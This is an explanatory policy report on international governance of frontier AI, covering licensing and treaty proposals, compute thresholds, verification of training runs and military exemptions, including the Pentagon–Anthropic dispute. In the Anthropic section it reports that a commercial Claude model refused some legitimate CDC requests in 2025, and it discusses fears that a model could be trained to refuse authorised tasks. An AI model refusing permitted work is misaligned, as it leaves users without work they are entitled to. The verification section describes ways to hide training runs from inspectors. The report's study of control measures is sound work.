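Companies could capture such a body too, because its staff would depend on them for technical knowledge. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, guards against this by giving environmental, social and business members equal shares of the vote, so companies cannot outvote everyone else. An AI body could do the same with developers, hospitals and civil society groups, although the developers would still know far more about their models.

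Country C would have a say in the standards and somewhere to complain if A's regulator did its job badly, but it would not get a vote on the hacking model.

### Licences and inspectors on the nuclear model

Belfield would also leave the licensing of each model to its home state, but he would add more checkpoints and enforce them through the supply of chips. At first, companies would only have to tell their government about very large training runs. Later they would need approval before training, based on a structured argument that the run was safe, and a second approval before release. Auditors would check how data centres used their chips. An international agency would monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

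Chips are a good point of control because few companies can make them. Belfield counts only one to three suppliers at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control. But his plan assumes that the best models will keep needing far more computing power, and he says it would be much less compelling otherwise. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Belfield's extra scrutiny starts at 10^26 operations, so much of the frontier could now escape it.

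The nuclear comparison has a second weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections are compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons but voluntary for the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, which are in the best position to refuse. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

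Licensing could also protect the companies that already lead. A large developer can spread the cost of safety arguments and audits over billions of dollars in sales, but a new company cannot. Belfield answers that the rules would not affect smaller companies, because only five to ten companies could afford frontier training. That answer is weaker if training gets cheaper. He also explores a joint project between the US government, its allies and companies that would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. It could reduce the pressure to race, but the governments behind it would have a reason to refuse licences to rivals.

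### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They therefore want to stop companies from training superintelligent systems, and their proposed limits apply long before deployment.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval |
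| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10^23 in further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would start below models that people already use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. The largest unmonitored group could reach the first threshold in

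10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 632,000 seconds,

or just over a week at full speed. Reaching 10^24 would take it two years.

Suppose a university in country A wants to train a medium-sized model to translate medical records. Country A reports the plan to the treaty's technical body and shows it the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China visit the data centre and check that the university uses only methods on an approved list. Either inspector can refuse approval or demand changes. If tests during training reveal worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause.

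The treaty has a list of approved methods because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would in five years achieve what now takes 243 (3^5) times as much computation. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Its drafters regret this unusually deep intrusion into science but consider it necessary. The list might also help established developers, because a start-up with a new and safer method would have to get it onto the list, and either superpower could veto that.

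Scher and colleagues would give permanent vetoes only to the United States and China, the two greatest powers in AI. This partly answers the objection that great powers will not accept a foreign veto. The two countries would form the executive council and could later expand it. They could invite other countries to take part in debates, but those countries would have no vote and would be bound by limits they could not change.

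Each superpower would still have to let the other's officials stop research on its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear forces, and carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because those inspectors checked what the other side had and did not approve its scientists' experiments in advance. Either country's inspectors could also refuse the other's training runs for commercial reasons.

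Countries that stay out of the treaty could gain by training models that members are not allowed to train. The treaty would deny these countries chips and allow sanctions against them, and would eventually allow unspecified action to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

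They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign this treaty, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. That makes a first agreement more likely, but chips would keep spreading during the negotiations. And because the treaty limits training, it would do little about a hacking model that the company had already trained, which customers in B could keep using.

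### What inspectors could find out

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could start visiting data centres and installing cameras immediately to check whether declared chips stay where they are. These measures would not reveal undeclared data centres, so Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking chips from the factory. Future chips could report their own location, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false one.

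It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat some of it to check that the record is true. They would then have to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a secret training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 percent of their time over 90 days. That leaves

10,000 × 24 × 90 × 0.05 = 1,080,000 chip-hours.

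At 40 percent of full speed, this is enough for about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of the time to rule out a banned run there. A government could also divide a run among several data centres, each with a few unexplained hours.

One promising countermeasure is to restrict how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. Answering users' questions requires little data transfer, but training across several sites requires a lot. Scher and Thiergart believe engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

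After a model is finished, secure hardware could prove that inspectors are testing the same version that customers use, without revealing its weights. This would prevent a company from getting approval by submitting a tamer version. It would not show that the model is safe, because the tests may miss dangerous behaviour. Inspectors also could not watch every copy unless the weights stayed inside data centres they monitored. Once someone has published the weights, inspections cannot establish how people are using them.

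Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, if they allowed enough physical access. Most of the technical methods still need years of research. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections are less sophisticated, but they are available now and could uncover a secret project that counting chips would miss.

### A narrow core

Stauffacher's proposal would require much less of governments. He draws on the rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, when countries agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure could endanger the world economy but kept control of ordinary banking regulation. For AI, binding rules would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and keep control of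 everything else.

A government that rejects world regulation of AI might accept this, since it would keep its own rules on privacy, speech and most products. Stauffacher also thinks most countries will refuse to join unless they get access to the technology in return. He suggests shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models, and warns that many poorer countries feel cheated by a similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Open models would help C's hospitals, but anyone planning to attack those hospitals could use the models too.

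Stauffacher's threshold is 10^26 to 10^27 operations combined with abilities well beyond earlier models. If a model must meet both conditions, most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall outside the rules, however good they were at hacking. Stauffacher expects regular reviews because computing power is becoming a worse guide to ability. On Kaplan's figures, the first review is already due. The core of Stauffacher's proposal is closer to a subject for negotiation than a licensing system, because he does not say who would approve a model or what would happen to a country that ignored a refusal.

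### When the limits would end

A treaty that restricts AI also has to specify when the restrictions end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

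Each possible condition for ending the limits has a problem. If the limits end on a fixed date, companies can prepare to race once the date passes. If they end after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep the limits can cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge whether AI has become safe enough, but governments may weigh unemployment or the risk of extinction differently from the panel.

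Finke recommends that the treaty initially last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. Member governments would have to agree to these conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one.

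Under Finke's plan, a government that wants the limits to end can refuse both the new conditions and an extension, and the treaty then appears to lapse. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits stay until the United States and China agree to relax them, so either country can keep them in place for decades. Anyone who fears superintelligence will prefer the rule in Scher's draft, while a country waiting for new medicines may prefer Finke's. Country C could decide only if it were a member under Finke's plan.

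### What companies and governments wanted in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limit could rise over time, but a developer would first have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold. OpenAI also said it had paused the training and testing of its strongest models in September to improve their safety and security.

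OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the correct word at position i. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but developers would have to use the same test text for their results to be comparable.

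Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own figures and offering to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. For example, the developer of the hacking model could train it to break into networks without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would not catch the new skill.

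Standards agreed among companies would not give any government a veto. They could also favour the companies that write them, which would choose the thresholds knowing how their own models measured up. OpenAI, however, says it wants a competitive industry, and it did lose something by pausing in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. A law would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but only a treaty could give other countries a say in it.

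The US government has shown no interest in such a treaty. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

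China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai. The plan covered shared rules and wider access to AI but did not offer other countries a veto over Chinese models. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Each government could do that by controlling its own companies, without approving anything the other did.

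The UN is the only forum where country C would certainly have a seat. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. Stauffacher proposes that the Dialogue negotiate his binding core and that the panel review the core's threshold. But the Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so governments would first have to expand the panel's mandate.

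On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human control, openness about risks and protection against misuse, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Independent experts would also check how companies managed risks, but Burnham did not propose licensing models.

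He would need American and Chinese support, and few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Politico expects him to begin with private talks and avoid any major step when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami this month.

On 4 December King Charles and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia presented ten principles for responsible AI, which say that humans must always be in control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles are not law, and the British government hopes for a firmer agreement among governments at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so country C will have no seat at the summit either unless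 it is one of those countries or belongs to one of the unions.

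## Why military systems are treated differently

Even if governments created an international body to authorise AI, it would probably have no authority over armed forces. Suppose country A's army buys the hacking model and uses it to shut down part of country C's power grid during a border conflict. Under nearly every AI law and proposal, A would not have to ask anyone abroad first. Armed forces sometimes need foreign consent for reasons that predate AI, such as when they have troops on another country's land or weapons that another country made.

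### What the exclusions cover

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. But a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force has to comply with the Act. The Act also applies when rescue workers borrow a military system.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would cover only civilian AI, as do the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

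Secrecy is the most practical reason for these exclusions. If A's army told C which flaws its model can find, C would repair them and the planned attack would fail. A foreign examiner could also learn how to fool a weapon, for example which paint pattern stops a drone from recognising a tank.

Governments also argue that no state should need another's approval to defend itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Because the world's highest court left that question open, governments are unlikely to let other countries veto the software in their missiles.

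A government that accepts limits wants proof that its rivals observe them too. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone whose operator approves every strike looks the same as one that picks its own targets, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Rivals sometimes agree to give notice when both benefit. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.

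These reasons are weaker for a general-purpose model that also has civilian customers. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 (Judge Rita Lin, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, but the same company makes them and they belong to the same family of models that businesses use.

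A law could therefore exempt the army's use of a model without exempting the model itself. The company would still have to test what the model can do and protect its weights, but the army could keep its plans and targets secret. The AI Act comes close to this for systems with both military and civilian customers. But a model built only for a government's own forces would be completely exempt, and it could be more dangerous than any model on sale.

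### Each state reviews its own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers, engineers and officers conduct this review, and the article does not require outside approval.

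Suppose country A wants a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without an operator choosing each target. The reviewers first establish what the drone does and how the army means to use it. They check whether any treaty A has joined bans it, as one treaty bans blinding lasers. Then they apply the general rules of war, asking whether the drone would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the army can direct it at military targets, and whether it can limit the effects on civilians. They need test results that show whether the drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor in the places where A expects to fight. The reviewers can clear the drone, reject it or set conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

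The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, although the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Among the countries that have joined, only a minority are publicly known to have a standing review procedure. No country has to publish its reviews, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) reports that no government has publicly disclosed one for an AI-driven cyber weapon. Some governments may have carried out careful reviews in secret, but C cannot tell whether they did.

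*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a companion paper by Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), proposes that states deposit the findings of their reviews of such weapons with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) within 90 days of a weapon becoming ready for use. Each review panel would include an independent AI expert and a specialist in the law of war. The ICRC could not stop the weapon, but an organization outside the government would know that a review existed.

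Systems that learn or receive frequent updates are hard to assess with a single review. Suppose A's drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, and the reviewers accept that. An update then makes the drone better at spotting camouflaged trucks but raises the error rate to one in 100. If the drones examine 5,000 civilian vehicles in a month, the expected number of mistakes rises from 5 to 50, an increase the original review did not cover.

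GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons, recommends a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. It also recommends that states stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during an operation. Some diplomats who discussed the draft in January 2026 worried about the word "significantly", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Their concern is reasonable, because the army that wants an update would also judge whether the change is big enough to need a review.

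A few participants also objected that the draft only recommended reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, pointed out that Article 36 already legally requires these reviews. An army that updates its drones every week could hardly repeat the whole review each time, but its reviewers could approve planned changes in advance, as the FDA does with medical software.

### Foreign bases and shared keys

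An army needs another country's permission to operate from that country's territory. In March 2003 the United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north. Turkey's parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but with 19 abstentions the motion fell just short of the required majority of members present. Although Turkey was an ally and far weaker militarily, the United States had to invade without the northern front it had planned.

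Some host states have also obtained a say over particular weapons. From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union. A February 1958 agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. British crews operated the missiles, and an American officer controlled the warheads. Each side had its own key, so neither could carry out a nuclear strike with a Thor without the other.

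This arrangement is the closest military precedent for a true foreign veto over deployment. It worked because the missiles stood on British soil and each country physically held something the other needed. It covered a single, one-time decision about weapons whose targets the two governments had already planned. Ireland and Denmark had no veto, although they might have suffered from Soviet retaliation.

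If A's army runs a targeting model on servers in country B, B is a host state too. It could demand a similar arrangement, in which the model starts only when both governments enter a code. But British officers could see whether a missile was being prepared for launch, while B might not know which of the thousands of jobs in a data centre is military. The codes would also control only whether the model starts. If it then chose its own targets for a week, B would have consented to those choices without seeing them.

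### Weapons that come with conditions

Countries that export arms often keep some control after delivery, as the United States does with nuclear fuel. The buyer promises not to pass the weapons on without the supplier's consent. In 2022 Germany twice asked Switzerland for permission to give Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns. Switzerland refused both times, citing its neutrality and a law against exporting arms to countries at war. Germany kept its promise, and the manufacturer Rheinmetall set up a new production line in Germany to make the ammunition.

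Germany had the same power over German-made Leopard 2 tanks. In January 2023 Poland wanted to send some of its own to Ukraine, and its prime minister suggested he might do so without German consent. Poland did apply for permission, and the next day Germany agreed and also promised tanks from its own stocks. The clause gave Germany control over the timing, but its allies made it very hard to refuse.

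Suppliers can restrict how a buyer uses a weapon as well as who gets it. The United States did not let Ukraine fire longer-range ATACMS missiles into Russia until November 2024, more than a year after Ukraine first used them. Ukraine had a strong reason to comply because it depended on American deliveries.

AI makes such restrictions easier to enforce but harder to write. A tank keeps working for years without its maker, but targeting software needs regular updates as the enemy changes its vehicles and tactics. A supplier can slowly make the software useless by withholding those updates. On 27 November 2026, Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse a battlefield and identify targets. Poland's defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, which would hold "all the keys". Banner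 and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* argues that this does not settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the deal in its third year.

A re-export clause for a system like Maven would also have to define what the buyer may not pass on. It would clearly cover a copy of the program. But if Poland's software identified a column of tanks and Poland sent the coordinates to Ukraine, no software would cross the border, much as only answers crossed it when foreigners used Fable 5. A supplier that wanted a say over such help would have to include the system's output in the contract and would then need access to the buyer's logs to check compliance, which few armies would agree to.

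The clause should cover updates too. If the supplier approved a system that recommends targets to an officer, the buyer should have to ask again before connecting it directly to a weapon. Otherwise a country could get consent for software that assists its officers and later use that software to replace them.

All of this protects the supplier's interests first. A country that fears the weapon benefits only if the supplier shares its concerns. Russia, for example, benefited from Swiss neutrality even though it had no rights under the contract.

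### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The December 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. An operator may still set limits beforehand, for example by limiting it to tanks within a certain area.

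On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the elements covered human judgement and control, prohibited weapons, ways to reduce risk and responsibility for harm, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

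The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

Each state also remained responsible for its own Article 36 reviews. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record, a few hours before the experts adopted their report, that each country would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations. The delegate added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

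The CCW's review conference in Geneva was supposed to decide what to do with this text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and around 100 supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Ukraine were among those open to a new protocol. Since all 128 parties to the CCW have to agree, any one of them can block a treaty.

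The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that a month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

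The December 2025 draft would not require A to tell C about a new autonomous weapon, let alone get C's consent. It only encourages states to exchange their review practices, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. The November decision leaves the experts free to add a duty to notify, but Turkey's objection to sharing code suggests that agreeing on one would be hard.

The binding treaty that campaigners want would not give C a vote on each weapon either. The ICRC (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A ban would probably be more useful to C than a right to be consulted, since C could not assess a secret weapon even if A asked for its opinion. However, it would be difficult to find out whether A obeys the ban.

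### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can also set conditions on military use, even by its own government. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

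The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon would never let its other suppliers hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

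The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with links to foreign adversaries. It did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, denied it a chance to respond and exceeded its powers under the first law. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to impose its conditions.

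The second case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised.

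Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both courts made a reasonable point about the technology. Anthropic could not interfere with a copy of Claude that the Pentagon was already running, which made sudden sabotage implausible. But it could train the next version to refuse more requests. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. A military that relies on a model for urgent work would reasonably worry about such refusals, whatever the supplier's intentions.

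But if unpredictability were reason enough to exclude Claude, the Pentagon would have to exclude other companies' models too. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

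Supporters of the designation focus more on control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in February that the company never objected to particular operations, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military kept using Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, which suggests that it found the model useful despite the two limits.

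On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, based on three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description of the terms is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

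Switzerland could enforce its refusal because it had a law and a buyer that respected the contract. Anthropic also had a contract, but its customer could punish the company. The limit on autonomous killing in Anthropic's terms would have covered people abroad, but the limit on mass surveillance mentioned only Americans. Country C therefore cannot rely on a foreign company to negotiate on its behalf.

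### Telling the legislature

A country's own parliament might be able to review its military AI even if foreign governments cannot. In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The duty would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a human approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure, but not purely defensive tools.

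The notice would confirm that the government had established who was responsible for the deployment and whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. Committee members could privately question the officials who carried out the review, then publish a summary without the secret parts. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write a hollow report but would struggle to defend it through several rounds of questions. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

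A comparison of committees in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States found that those in at most one country could lawfully receive such a notice today. The exception is the United States, where the intelligence committees could receive one only for covert action. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, and Britain's may review one only if the prime minister agrees that it is no longer under way. American law requires a quarterly briefing on all the Pentagon's cyber operations from the previous three months, but Congress must be told within 48 hours about a raid to capture or kill a particular person.

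Malik and colleagues admit that the proposal has a weakness. The duty to notify would begin only once the government had determined who bore command responsibility for the system, so a government that never made this determination would never have to notify anyone. They would fix this by tying the duty to the authorisation, so that officials could not avoid it by leaving the paperwork unfinished. Even then, a committee could not ask about an authorisation it did not know about.

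Nayak and colleagues go further and would require the legislature to approve any autonomous cyber weapon that could attack civilian targets before the state deploys it. Either rule would make A's government answer to A's voters, but not to other countries. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which American prosecutors blamed on Russian military intelligence, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Briefing Russia's parliament would not have warned the other 64 or given them a vote.

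### Commercial and military systems compared

The table compares the hacking model on sale with the same model in the hands of A's army.

| | Commercial system | Military system |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on deployment | Usually the developer, unless A restricts exports or B requires approval | A's government and armed forces |
| Who abroad can refuse | B, for its own market | A host state, for its territory; a foreign arms supplier, if the contract gives it a say |
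| Who examines the system | The developer, sometimes with outside testers or a regulator | A's own reviewers, if A conducts reviews |
| What outsiders learn | Published test results and, for some regulators, confidential reports | Usually nothing before use |
| What happens after an update | New tests or a new approval, where the law requires them | A decides whether to repeat its review |
| What happens on breach | Fines, a ban on sales or loss of access to a market | A supplier can stop deliveries and a host can withdraw permission; C can protest and claim compensation, but may find no court with jurisdiction |
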